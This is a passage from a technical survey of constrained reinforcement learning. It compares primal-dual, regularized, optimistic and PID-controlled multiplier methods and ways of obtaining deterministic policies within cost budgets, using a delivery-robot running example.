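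This count leaves out rounds that exceed the budget by less than ε. To include them, a designer can train with a lower budget, so that any policy over the real budget exceeds the training budget by at least the margin between the two. With a strong violation of 100 and a margin of 0.1, at most 1,000 of the 10,000 rounds can exceed the real budget. For the robot, this margin lowers the expected reward by only 0.06. The same calculation for the T^0.93 bound, with a margin of 0.72, allows 72% of the rounds to exceed the budget.

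A bound on strong violation also makes it safer to deploy a single policy drawn at random from training. If the strong violation is 100 over 10,000 rounds, the drawn policy has at most a 0.25% chance of exceeding the budget by 4 or more, compared with 60% for the robot's cycle. But the bound alone does not rule out that the final round's policy exceeds the budget by that much.

### Swings in a small experiment

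Müller and colleagues (2024) tested whether cancellation occurs in practice, using a randomly generated constrained problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. Rewards and constraints drawn independently would hardly have conflicted, and the limit would have been easy to meet. They therefore set the constraint signal to roughly one minus the reward, plus a little noise, so that actions with a high reward tended to count against the constraint.

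One experiment compared the standard primal-dual algorithm with a regularized version over 4,000 episodes. Each algorithm ran five times with each of six settings, and the reported results are for its best setting. The standard algorithm's policies kept swinging between violating the constraint and satisfying it with room to spare, while the regularized algorithm's policies settled down. The standard algorithm did better on the weak measures, which let good and bad episodes cancel, but the regularized one did better on the strong measures, which don't.

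A higher learning rate made the standard algorithm swing faster, but only regularization made the swings smaller. The same holds for the robot, whose policies have a cost of either 10 or 0 at any step size.

The experiment shows that cancellation can happen in a problem built to have a conflict, but not how common it is. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the standard algorithm's strong violation may appear to grow more slowly than T, but they infer from the persistent swings that it will keep growing in proportion to T. They also chose their own algorithm's settings by experiment, because with the values in their theorem it would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

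### Reaching √T without linear programs

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, claim bounds of order √T for an efficient primal-dual algorithm, CPD-PO. No algorithm can improve on this rate for regret in general, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. CPD-PO sets the Lagrange multiplier to zero when the current policy appears to be within the budget and to a fixed high value otherwise, rather than using regularization.

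In the robot's five-round cycle, the multiplier changes gradually and lags behind the policy, so each round's policy scores more than 7.6, the reward of the best policy within the budget. The shortcut scores well because the multiplier is still low, and the cautious route scores well because the multiplier is still high and the robot gets credit for unused budget.

CPD-PO removes both advantages. Suppose its high value for the robot is 1. Always taking the shortcut then scores 10 − 4 = 6, and always taking the cautious route scores 4, with no credit for the unused budget. No policy scores more than 7.6, so shortfalls from 7.6 are never negative. The policy updates guarantee a total score at most about √T below that of the best policy within the budget, which scores at least 7.6 in every round, so the shortfalls add up to at most order √T. Each unit of cost over the budget adds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4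 to a shortfall, so the strong violation is also at most of order √T. Stradi and colleagues show that the argument still holds when the agent must estimate costs, because the estimation errors also add up to order √T.

To set the high value, the designer has to know the largest margin by which any policy can stay below all the budgets. Stradi and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how well the jumping multiplier works in practice.

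### Later results

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) drops the assumption that some policy stays strictly below the budget. Its algorithm's strong violation still grows more slowly than T if the costs come from a fixed distribution. If the costs can change arbitrarily between episodes, the guarantee covers only weak violation.

*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (October 2026) covers problems with very many states that a limited number of features can describe. It proves √T bounds on regret and strong violation that depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. To do so, it updates the multiplier by adding up only positive estimated violations. Such a rule could easily ruin the reward. If the robot always picked the best route for the current multiplier, the multiplier would rise from 0.35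 to 0.55 and 0.75 and then stay there. The robot would never exceed its limit again, but it would take the cautious route forever and lose 3.6 per round, which the regret bound rules out.

Zuo and colleagues aim for a strong violation that hardly grows. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, combines regularization with a safety margin that shrinks like t^(−1/6), where t is the round. Earlier work on weak violation used the sum of all the margins to offset the sum of all the violations. Under strong violation, a margin in one round cannot offset a violation in another, so FlexDOME keeps the margin in each round at least about as large as the error it has to cover. After an initial phase, the remaining violations add up to a nearly constant amount. Because the margins also reduce the reward in every round, the strong regret is of order T^(5/6).

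| Algorithm | Strong violation | Strong regret | Increase in rounds that halves the bound on average violation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (2020) | √T | √T | 4 times | large linear program in every episode |
| OptAug-CMDP (2023) | √T | √T | 4 times | needs a known safe policy, costly rounds |
| Regularized primal-dual (2024) | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | 16,384 times | very slow rate |
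| CPD-PO (2024) | √T | √T | 4 times | needs the size of the safety margin |
| FlexDOME (2026) | nearly constant | T^(5/6) | 2 times | slower regret, large constant |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be very large. In FlexDOME's proof, every episode of the initial phase may violate the limit. The length of this phase grows with the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. For five steps, that power alone is about 2 million.

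Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps. It kept violations near zero, while the standard primal-dual algorithm kept swinging. Without its regularization, FlexDOME also swung severely. The experiments do not test the safety margins the theorem requires, because Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 to make the algorithm less conservative.

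### Learning without violations needs prior knowledge

None of the algorithms in the table guarantees that every policy stays within the budget during learning. Müller and colleagues (2024) point out that such a guarantee is impossible without further assumptions, because an agent that knows nothing about an action must try it at least once to learn that it is unsafe.

Prior knowledge can keep the strong violation at zero throughout learning. Suppose the robot knows that the cautious route costs 0 and that no route costs more than 20, but doesn't know the cost of the shortcut. It can take the shortcut with probability 0.3, since its expected cost is then at most 6 whatever the shortcut costs. Once it learns that the shortcut costs 10, it can raise the probability to 0.6.

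Vignola and colleagues apply a similar idea to robots with unknown dynamics. They assume a rough model of the dynamics, a known limit on its error, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that limit. Their algorithm samples models from this range and accepts only policies that satisfy a tightened cost limit in all of them. With enough samples, at least one model is very likely to be close to the truth, so a policy that is safe in all of them is very likely to be safe in reality. The theory can require many samples, but they found that far fewer were enough in practice.

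Some earlier algorithms for "conservative exploration" also rely on a known safe policy. The agent follows this policy until it has built up enough of a margin for a risky trial, so safe episodes still offset later unsafe ones. Efroni and colleagues say that these algorithms perform poorly in practice because they are too cautious.

### Zero strong violation with costly episodes

Strong violation depends on each policy's expected cost. The policy that takes the shortcut with probability 0.6 has an expected cost of exactly 6, so it adds nothing to the strong violation, even though 60% of its deliveries have a cost of 10.

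In the five-round cycle, as under the 0.6 policy, 60% of deliveries cost 10. Adding up only the amounts by which individual deliveries exceed the budget gives an average of 2.4 per delivery for both. But the strong violation is 2.4 per round for the cycle and zero for the 0.6 policy. A pedestrian on the shortcut would notice little difference between them, whereas an engineer who inspected the policy before each delivery would see one, because in the cycle the policy already determines the route.

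The score can also depend on how the operator describes the system, even when the robot drives the same routes. Suppose the depot draws one of the cycle's five policies at random before each delivery. If the operator treats the draw as part of a single mixture policy, the expected cost is 6 and the strong violation is zero. If the operator scores each policy after it is drawn, the strong violation again averages 2.4 per delivery.

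The ten-step agent that tosses one coin per episode also has a strong violation of zero, although half of its episodes cost twice the budget. To limit the cost of individual episodes, an operator has to record the actual cost of each one.

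## Training methods that converge to a single policy

However long the delivery robot trains, its training rounds produce policies with a cost of 10 or 0, and only their average stays within the budget of 6. A training method has last-iterate convergence, as Müller and colleagues define it, if the reward shortfall and budget excess of the policy from round t both shrink to zero as t grows. An operator can then deploy the final policy and delete the rest. Since late rounds hardly exceed the budget, strong violation also grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

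The robot's training would have to settle on taking the shortcut with probability 0.6. At the correct Lagrange multiplier, which is also 0.6, every probability gets the same score, so the score doesn't favor 0.6 over 0.9. Some methods change the score so that it has a single best policy. Others keep the score and change the updates so that the swings die out.

### An entropy bonus

The entropy of a policy in a state, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), measures how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the actions. It is 0 for a deterministic choice and ln 2, about 0.69, for a fair coin. Many methods add this quantity to the reward, multiplied by an entropy weight τ. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, its score becomes

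4 + 6p − λ(10p − 6) + τH(p),

where H(p) is the entropy. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = (6 − 10λ)/τ, which is the same as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(6 − 10λ)/τ)).

The best probability is now a logistic function of the multiplier λ, so it falls smoothly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as λ rises, instead of jumping at λ = 0.6. Each multiplier has a single best policy, with a single expected cost, so training can reach the right policy by finding the right multiplier. At τ = 1, the probability is 0.6 when λ is about 0.56.

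A small entropy weight makes the curve steep, and a small error in the multiplier then changes the policy a great deal.

| Entropy weight τ | Multiplier at which expected cost is 6 | Expected cost if the multiplier is 0.05 too low | Expected cost if it is 0.05 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.596 | 9.96 | 0.1 |

Near the budget, the robot's expected cost changes by about 24/τ for each unit of λ. Lu and colleagues prove a general bound on this sensitivity that is also proportional to 1/τ.

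A large entropy weight has the opposite drawback, because it rewards randomness that the best policy doesn't need. This has no effect with two routes, where the budget alone fixes the probability at 0.6. With the canal path added, the robot's best policy takes it 80% of the time and the shortcut 20%, and earns 8.4. At τ = 1, the best policy with an expected cost of 6 takes the cautious route 12.5% of the time, the canal path 55% and the shortcut 32.5%, and earns 8.15. At τ = 0.1, the loss is too small to matter. A designer who wants a policy close to the true optimum therefore has to choose a small τ and then find the multiplier very precisely.

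### Dual descent

Dual descent searches for that multiplier directly. In every round, it finds the best policy for the current multiplier, including the entropy bonus, and measures its expected cost C. It then updates

λ ← max(0, (1 − ημ)λ + η(C − b)),

where η is the step size and μ ≥ 0 is the weight of an optional penalty on large multipliers. With μ = 0, this is the price update from the robot's five-round cycle. The difference is in the policy, which now responds gradually to the price.

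Starting again from λ = 0.35 with η = 0.05, but with τ = 1, the five rounds go as follows.

| Round | Multiplier | Probability of the shortcut | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.92 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 0.565 | 0.59 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 0.558 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.60 | 6.0 |

Without the entropy bonus, the costs were 10, 10, 0, 10 and 0. With it, the excess cost shrinks as the multiplier approaches the right value, and so do the changes to the multiplier. The dual function, which gives the best score for each multiplier, had a corner at 0.6. The bonus rounds off this corner, so the update becomes ordinary gradient descent on a smooth convex curve.

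The robot's multiplier settles only if the step size η is below about τ/12, so an entropy weight τ ten times smaller requires steps ten times smaller. With τ = 0.1 and the same η as before, the costs are 10, 9.9, 0, 10 and 0.1, which is nearly the old cycle.

The penalty μ speeds up convergence but introduces a bias. When the multiplier stops changing, the update implies C − b = μλ, so the final policy exceeds the budget by μλ. The robot's final expected cost is 6.06 with τ = μ = 0.1 and 6.54 with τ = μ = 1. A designer can correct for this by training with a slightly lower budget.

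Lu and colleagues use a method with two loops. The outer loop changes the multiplier, and the inner loop finds the policy for each multiplier with several updates of an entropy-regularized natural policy gradient. After the last round, the algorithm computes a new policy for the final multiplier, and the guarantee covers that policy. If μ = 0, the algorithm first averages the multipliers from all rounds and computes the policy for that average. Averaging multipliers takes almost no storage and avoids the problems of averaging neural networks.

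### Updating policy and multiplier together

Solving a whole reinforcement learning problem before each price change takes a lot of computation. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, proposed an algorithm with a single loop that makes one policy update and one multiplier update per round, both with the same step size. They add the entropy bonus to the policy's score and a quadratic penalty to the multiplier. Müller and colleagues simplified the policy update to

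π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) · exp(η Q_t(s, a)),

where Q_t(s, a) is the expected total of r − λ_t c − τ ln π_t if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π_t. The multiplier update is the one above with μ = τ, plus an upper limit.

The robot needs only two numbers, the multiplier λ and the log-odds of the shortcut, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). The updates become

z ← (1 − ητ)z + η(6 − 10λ),

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(10p − 6).

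Regularization multiplies any deviation from the resting point by an extra factor of 1 − ητ in every round, so the pair (z, λ) spirals inward if the steps are small enough. Without regularization, the pair keeps circling and never settles.

The spiral can be very slow. With a step size of τ/24, the distance to the resting point shrinks by a factor of 2.7 in about 50 rounds at τ = 1 and about 5,000 rounds at τ = 0.1. The number of rounds grows like 1/τ² because a smaller τ weakens the inward pull and also requires smaller steps.

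Ding and colleagues keep every action's probability above a fixed floor, because the term ln π_t could otherwise become arbitrarily large. Enforcing the floor requires solving a small optimization problem at each update. Müller and colleagues use a different proof that doesn't need the floor, and they cover several cost limits at once. They call this extension non-trivial, whereas Ding and colleagues state that they assume a single limit only to simplify the notation and that their theory readily generalizes. With several limits, a policy's excess over one can be masked by slack in another, so Müller and colleagues allow the multipliers a wider range than usual.

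*Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) regularizes only the multiplier and omits the entropy bonus. Its algorithm, C-PG, alternates a gradient step on the policy's parameters with a multiplier step that includes a penalty of weight ω. The best multiplier for a given policy is then its excess cost divided by ω, so the policy effectively maximizes reward minus the squared excess divided by 2ω. For the robot, this gives a final expected cost of 6 + 0.6ω.

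Regularizing one side is enough for the robot because the rotation carries any deviation in the policy over to the multiplier, where the penalty reduces it. The spiral contracts half as fast as it would with both terms. In general, the proof also requires that, for every multiplier, any policy with a small gradient is close to the best one, so that training can't get stuck at a poor policy. This method is meant for robots with continuous states and actions, where many proofs for finite problems don't apply.

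### Optimistic updates

Regularization shifts the resting point away from the true solution. Optimistic updates avoid this by changing only the direction of each step. *ReLOAD* uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one:

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) · exp(η(2q_t(s, a) − q_{t−1}(s, a))),

λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + η(2C_t − C_{t−1} − b)),

where q_t(s, a) is the expected total of r − λ_t c after taking a in s. If the robot's expected cost rises from 4 to 7 between two rounds, the standard update raises the price by η(7 − 6) = η. The optimistic update raises it by η(14 − 4 − 6) = 4η, as if the cost were going to keep rising. Once the cost stops changing, the two updates are the same, so the resting point is the exact solution.

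In the standard illustration, one player picks x to make the product xy small and the other picks y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0. The standard gradient step is always at right angles to the line from the current point to the solution, so the distance to the solution grows by a fraction of about η²/2 per round, where η is the step size. The gradient turns as the point moves around the solution, and the change from one gradient to the next points outward. Since the players move against their gradients, adding this change to the current gradient pulls the point inward by a fraction of about η². The distance then shrinks by a fraction of about η²/2 per round. Near the robot's solution, the same calculation gives a reduction of 12η² per round, or 3% with η = 0.05.

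*ReLOAD* proves that using the optimistic update only for the multiplier, which would conveniently leave the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged, does not guarantee convergence. In the xy game, one optimistic player provides half the inward pull that two would, which is just enough to cancel the outward drift, so the point keeps circling.

The convergence theorem applies to updates of occupancy measures. Müller and colleagues describe this algorithm as hypothetical because nobody can carry out its updates efficiently. The practical version updates policies instead, and *ReLOAD* does not prove that it converges. With neural networks, the agent must also keep a copy of the previous value network, because each batch of experience contains different states and the old and new estimates must be for the same states.

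In the experiments, the practical version reduced the swings considerably. One task was to walk while keeping the body below a certain height. In single runs, the standard agent usually ended up either lying on the floor, which satisfies the limit, or walking upright, which exceeds it. The optimistic agent learned to walk on its knees. When several runs were averaged, the standard agent's learning looked stable because swings in different runs canceled out. A published learning curve averaged over runs can therefore hide oscillation, just as an average over rounds can.

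The paper also tested an agent trained with a fixed multiplier, set to the average of the standard agents' final multipliers. This agent performed worse than the optimistic agent, as one would expect from the scalarization fallacy.

Ding and colleagues also propose an optimistic algorithm, which updates the policy directly. They prove that its error shrinks by a constant factor per round, but the factor depends on the problem and can be extremely close to 1.

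### Rates and assumptions

Many of the earlier proofs assume coverage, meaning that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. A robot that always starts at its depot violates this assumption. Lu and colleagues remove it, first for the two-loop method. That method needs on the order of 1/ε² policy updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reach an error of ε in both reward and constraint. Without the penalty on the multiplier, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴.

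They then reduce the inner loop to a single policy update, which turns dual descent into a primal-dual method. The multiplier changes only a little in each round, so the best policy for it does too. If each round starts from the previous policy, one update is enough to keep up with the best policy. The proof bounds the gap between the current policy and the best one by a constant fraction of the previous gap, plus the distance the best policy has moved. The resulting order is 1/ε⁵.

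If training starts from a policy very close to the first target, the order improves to 1/ε^3.5 with one policy update per round. In this region each update roughly squares the error, and small multiplier steps keep every later policy there. With K updates per round, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K, which gives 2.75 for two updates and about 2.4 for three. Most of the benefit of the inner loop therefore comes from its first few updates.

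The table follows the comparison that Lu and colleagues make for finite problems.

| Method | Policy updates for error ε | Increase in updates that halves ε | Coverage assumption | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | yes | one cost limit, floor on action probabilities |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | ln(1/ε) | a fixed number more | yes | one cost limit, constants may be unbounded |
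| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times | no | episodes of fixed length |
| Montenegro and colleagues | 1/ε² | 4 times | yes | constants may be unbounded |
| Lu and colleagues, two loops | 1/ε² | 4 times | no | near-exact policy for every multiplier |
| Lu and colleagues, one loop | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times | no | none |
| Lu and colleagues, one loop, good start | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times | no | near-exact policy for the first multiplier |

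Most of these results require that some policy stay strictly within every limit. Montenegro and colleagues instead assume that the Lagrangian has a saddle point, a policy and multiplier that are each best against the other. The rates in the table are upper bounds for algorithms that can evaluate policies exactly. A logarithmic rate with an unbounded constant may be slower in practice than 1/ε^3.5, so the order of the rows doesn't predict which method will train fastest.

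Lu and colleagues extend their one-loop result to problems with very many states by describing each state and action with a limited number of features. The features must approximate the agent's scores to within an error of order ε⁴, which is about 0.0001 for ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

Their smallest experiment is the single decision between two actions on which the standard primal-dual method oscillated. One action earns a reward of 1, and the other adds 1 to a second quantity that must average at least 0.7, so the best policy takes the second action 70% of the time. The new method converged to this policy over 1,000 rounds. The test is easy because, with a single decision and their choice of step size, one policy update lands exactly on the best policy for the current multiplier. The experiment therefore shows that the entropy bonus stops the cycling, but not how well a single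 update follows the best policy as the multiplier changes.

Two larger experiments test this. In one, an agent crosses a grid of 21 states beside a chasm, and in the other, a diver avoids landmines among 25 states. The new method converged faster than five others, including *ReLOAD* and the methods of Ding and colleagues and Müller and colleagues, and it did so without oscillations. Both problems are tiny, however. Both also used a uniformly random starting state, so the coverage assumption held and the experiments don't measure the benefit of removing it.

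### PID control of the multiplier

Engineers who train neural networks more often use a method from control theory. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the multiplier as a control that is adjusted to keep the cost at the budget. The standard update adds up all past excesses over the budget, which control engineers call integral control. It reacts late because the sum keeps growing until the cost has fallen back to the budget, and by then the multiplier is too high.

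They describe the swings with an equation from a 1988 paper by Platt and Barr. Suppose an algorithm minimizes f(x) subject to g(x) = 0 by moving x continuously down the gradient of f + λg, while λ rises at the rate αg(x). Then

x″ + A x′ + α g(x)∇g(x) = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g,

where x′ and x″ are the velocity and acceleration of x. This is the equation of a mass on a spring, and A is the friction. If A is positive, the swings die out.

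For the robot, x is the probability p of taking the shortcut, f is the negative reward and g is the excess cost 10p − 6. Both f and g are linear in p, so their second derivatives are zero and there is no damping. The equation becomes p″ + 100α(p − 0.6) = 0, and p oscillates around 0.6 forever. The same holds for any finite constrained problem written in terms of occupancy measures, because reward and cost are linear in those measures. An entropy bonus adds damping by giving f curvature.

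Stooke and colleagues add damping through the multiplier. They include a proportional term, so the multiplier responds to the current excess cost as well as the sum of past excesses. In the continuous model, the multiplier then changes at the rate αg + βg′, where g is the excess cost, and the robot's equation gains a friction term, 100βp′. The solution doesn't move, because the extra term is zero once the cost stops changing.

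A derivative term reacts to how fast the cost is changing. In the robot's equation, it only makes the mass heavier, which slows the swings without damping them. In their algorithm, the derivative term acts only when cost is rising, so it can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit. With excess Δ = C − b, the update is

I ← max(0, I + Δ),

λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, C − C_prev)),

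where C_prev is the previous cost and K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the three terms. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the standard method.

An optimistic multiplier update is the same as proportional and integral control with K_P = K_I, apart from the cutoffs at zero. In the xy game, that setting only just cancels the outward drift, and a larger K_P makes the point spiral inward. Stooke and colleagues used a much larger ratio, K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01, in one of their main experiments. So the negative result in *ReLOAD* about a single optimistic player doesn't rule out a multiplier with much stronger proportional control.

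The damping works only if the policy changes gradually. If the robot fully optimized its route in every round, its expected cost would be 0 or 10 at every multiplier except 0.6, and no control rule could hold it at 6.

Stooke and colleagues tested their method in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals among hazards for 1,000 steps per episode. With the standard method, costs overshot the limit or oscillated in most environments. Proportional control removed most of the oscillation, including for a four-legged robot with 12 joints at cost limits from 50 to 200. Raising K_I alone also reduced the oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

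The researchers summarized their results by the strong violation during training, estimated from samples. Proportional control lowered it in all four environments they studied in detail, for values of K_I below 0.1. Each result averaged four training runs. These measurements do not guarantee convergence, and the researchers left a rigorous analysis of the extra terms to future work.

*ReLOAD* later compared the two approaches on five simulated control tasks, chosen because they make standard agents oscillate. The tasks limited quantities such as height, speed and joint torque. On all five, the optimistic agents finished training with a higher score than PID control, where the score was the task reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit. An established benchmark had limits so extreme that agents hardly oscillated, so good results on it don't show that a method can prevent oscillation.

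### What a converged policy still does

Convergence gives the depot a single policy to install, but 60% of the robot's deliveries still cost 10.

An entropy bonus can even increase the share of high-cost deliveries. With the canal path available, an entropy weight of 1 raises the share of deliveries that cost 10 from 20% to 32.5%. The expected cost stays at 6, but the variance rises from 4 to about 10.

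Some methods converge to a distribution over policies. One version of C-PG, by Montenegro and colleagues, learns a probability distribution from which the agent draws a policy's parameters, and the resulting policy is often deterministic. The constraint applies to the expected cost averaged over these draws, so the method again converges to a mixture policy. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the same algorithm to look for a deterministic policy, which raises the separate problem of how the cost changes when the randomness is removed.

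## Replacing a randomized policy with a deterministic one

An owner who will not accept a randomly chosen route for the robot needs a deterministic policy, which is also easier to test. If a randomized policy takes a dangerous action with probability 1 in 1,000 in some state, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials in that state for a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once. With a deterministic policy, one trial is enough to see which action it takes in that state. After an accident, an investigator can rerun a deterministic policy on the logged states and get the same actions.

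*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* gives coordination between agents as another reason to avoid randomness. If two robots meet at a narrow gate and each goes ahead with probability ½, half the time either both go or both wait.

### Taking the most likely action

The simplest deterministic replacement rounds the policy to the most likely action in each state, which puts the delivery robot over its budget of 6. With a budget of 4, the best randomized policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.4 and earns 6.4, while the rounded policy never takes it and earns 4. So rounding can exceed the budget or leave it unused, depending on whether the shortcut's probability is above or below one half. Lowering the budget from 5.1 to 4.9 reduces the randomized policy's expected cost by 0.2 and the rounded policy's by 10.

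The errors add up over many decisions. Suppose a route has 100 junctions, each with a shortcut that costs 1, and the trained policy takes each shortcut with probability 0.51. Its expected cost is 51, but the rounded policy costs 100. If the probability were 0.49, the rounded policy would take no shortcuts.

Rounding a randomized policy to a deterministic one does less damage if the policy randomizes in few states. Corner solutions of the linear program randomize in at most one state per budget, so rounding changes their decisions in few states. A policy trained with an entropy bonus randomizes in every state, so rounding changes its behavior in all of them.

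Rounding keeps the policy within the budget if the most likely action is a moderate one. With the canal path available and an entropy weight of 1, the trained robot takes the canal path 55% of the time. The rounded policy always takes it, which stays within the budget and earns only 0.15 less than the randomized policy. An operator can check whether a rounded policy stays within the budget by running it and measuring its cost before installing it.

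### Three junctions and a budget of 8

Suppose a robot passes three junctions in a row, each with an optional shortcut. The first gains 6 and costs 5, the second gains 5 and costs 4, and the third gains 4 and costs 3. The budget for the whole trip is 8.

A robot that may randomize should prioritize the shortcuts with the highest gain per unit of cost. The third shortcut gains 1.33 per unit, the second 1.25 and the first 1.2. Taking the third and second uses 7 units of the budget and gains 9. The remaining unit is a fifth of the first shortcut's cost, so the robot takes that shortcut with probability 0.2 and gains another 1.2 on average.

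| Policy | First | Second | Third | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best randomized | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 10.2 | 8 |
| Rounded down | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Rounded up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 12 |
| Best deterministic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 8 |

The best deterministic policy skips the second shortcut, which the best randomized policy always takes. An engineer who started from the randomized policy and tried both actions at the one junction where it randomizes would therefore miss the best deterministic policy.

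Switching to a deterministic policy loses only 0.2 here, compared with 3.6 for the robot with two routes. In a chain like this one, the optimal randomized policy randomizes over at most one shortcut, so always skipping that shortcut loses less than the gain from taking it. On a route with hundreds of small shortcuts, the loss would hardly matter.

Choosing which shortcuts to take at the junctions is a knapsack problem, in which a hiker with a bag of limited capacity picks from items that each have a value and a weight. The shortcuts are the items and the budget is the capacity. A deterministic robot must take each item whole or leave it, but a randomized robot can take a fraction of an item, which makes its problem easy because it only has to sort the items by value per unit of weight.

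Three junctions allow 8 combinations, but 30 allow more than a billion. Any knapsack problem can be rewritten as a chain of junctions, so a fast method for finding the best deterministic policy would also solve every knapsack problem. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* credits the hardness result for expected-cost budgets to a 2000 paper by Eugene Feinberg.

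Exact methods exist, but they can be slow. One adds a yes-or-no variable z(s, a) to the linear program for every state and action, with the conditions

x(s, a) ≤ z(s, a)/(1 − γ) and Σ_a z(s, a) ≤ 1.

Here x(s, a) is the occupancy measure and γ is the discount factor. The first condition lets the policy take only actions with z = 1, and the second allows only one such action per state. If z could be fractional, randomized solutions would be possible again. Dolgov and Durfee also use a program with yes-or-no variables, for agents that share vehicles and other equipment. Their problem, which is NP-complete, limits which actions a policy may use at all rather than the expected cost of those actions.

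### Demanding reward instead of limiting cost

A near-optimal deterministic policy is much easier to find than an optimal one. The algorithm in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* finds a deterministic policy that stays within the budget and whose reward is as close as the designer likes to the best a deterministic policy can achieve within that budget. It reverses the problem, minimizing the budget used to collect a required amount of reward.

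The required amount, called the value demand and written v, becomes part of the state. An agent in state s with demand v chooses an action a and also sets a new demand v_{s′} for every state s′ that might come next. These choices must satisfy

r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · v_{s′} ≥ v,

so the immediate reward plus the average of the future demands covers the present demand. The cheapest way to meet a demand from a given state no longer depends on what happens elsewhere. The algorithm can therefore use backward induction, which a limit on expected cost normally rules out.

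For the three junctions, working back from the last one gives the lowest cost of meeting each demand at the start.

| Gain demanded at the start | Lowest cost |
|---|---|
| more than 0, up to 4 | 3 |
| up to 5 | 4 |
| up to 6 | 5 |
| up to 9 | 7 |
| up to 10 | 8 |
| up to 11 | 9 |
| up to 15 | 12 |

The robot starts with a demand of 10, the largest it can meet at a cost of no more than 8. It takes the first shortcut, which gains 6 and leaves a demand of 4. The lowest-cost way to gain 4 is to skip the second shortcut and take the third.

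The calculation is harder if chance decides where the agent goes next. Suppose an action leads to one of 20 districts, and the agent can demand one of two amounts of reward in each. That action then has more than a million combinations of demands, and finding the one with the lowest cost is a knapsack problem. The algorithm considers the districts one at a time and keeps a running total of the reward demanded so far. It rounds the total down to the nearest point on a grid, so that many combinations share the same total, and keeps only the lowest-cost combination for each total.

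Rounding errors build up over the possible next states as well as over time. With H steps, S states and a tolerated loss of ε, the grid points are therefore ε/(H(S + 1) + 1) apart. The method rounds rewards but not costs. Rounding a demand down makes it easier to meet, so the minimum cost of meeting it cannot rise, and the only loss is in reward. If the robot's starting demand had to be a multiple of 3, the highest one achievable within the budget would be 9. The robot would take the second and third shortcuts, staying within the budget but gaining 1 less than it could.

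With A actions and rewards of at most r_max per step, the running time is polynomial, of order H⁷S⁵A·r_max³/ε³. For H = 10 steps, S = 10 states, A = 2 actions, r_max = 1 and a tolerated loss of ε = 1, this is about 2 trillion operations, and halving the tolerated loss multiplies that by eight. It is an open question whether a much faster scheme exists. A second version of the algorithm bounds the relative error instead, and handles very large rewards better as long as none are negative.

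The resulting policy has a kind of memory, because the agent keeps track of its current demand. The agent may act differently on two visits to the same state if it arrives with different demands, so an inspector needs to know both the state and the demand to predict the action.

### More than one limit

The algorithm handles only one limit at a time, either on expected cost or on the cost of every possible episode. In the second case, a deterministic optimal policy always exists anyway. The algorithm cannot handle a chance constraint, which caps the probability of exceeding a budget.

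Two limits make it hard even to find a deterministic policy that meets both. Suppose that at three junctions the robot has to choose between a northern and a southern street, making 5, 4 and 3 units of noise in the district it drives through. Neither district may get more than 6 units. The total is 12, so each district would have to get exactly 6, but 5, 4 and 3 cannot be split into two groups of 6. If the robot tosses a fair coin at each junction, each district gets 6 units on average, so both limits are met on average.

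Deciding whether a long list of numbers has such an even split is a standard NP-complete problem. In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan (2025) therefore allows costs to exceed their budgets by a small amount ε. The method returns a policy that earns at least as much as the best deterministic policy within the true budgets, or correctly reports that no deterministic policy meets them. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of limits, including chance constraints.

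The agent now carries a remaining budget for each limit instead of demands for reward. When it acts, it assigns a budget to every possible next state, so that the immediate cost plus the average of these budgets stays within the current budget. The algorithm rounds the running totals of cost, so the final cost may slightly exceed the limit.

A designer who cannot accept any excess could subtract ε from the budget beforehand. This can lower the reward considerably, since the best deterministic reward changes in jumps. If the budget at the three junctions falls from 8 to 7.9, the best deterministic gain drops from 10 to 9, while the best randomized gain drops by only 0.12. With two limits, subtracting ε may leave no feasible deterministic policy.

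### When the environment supplies the randomness

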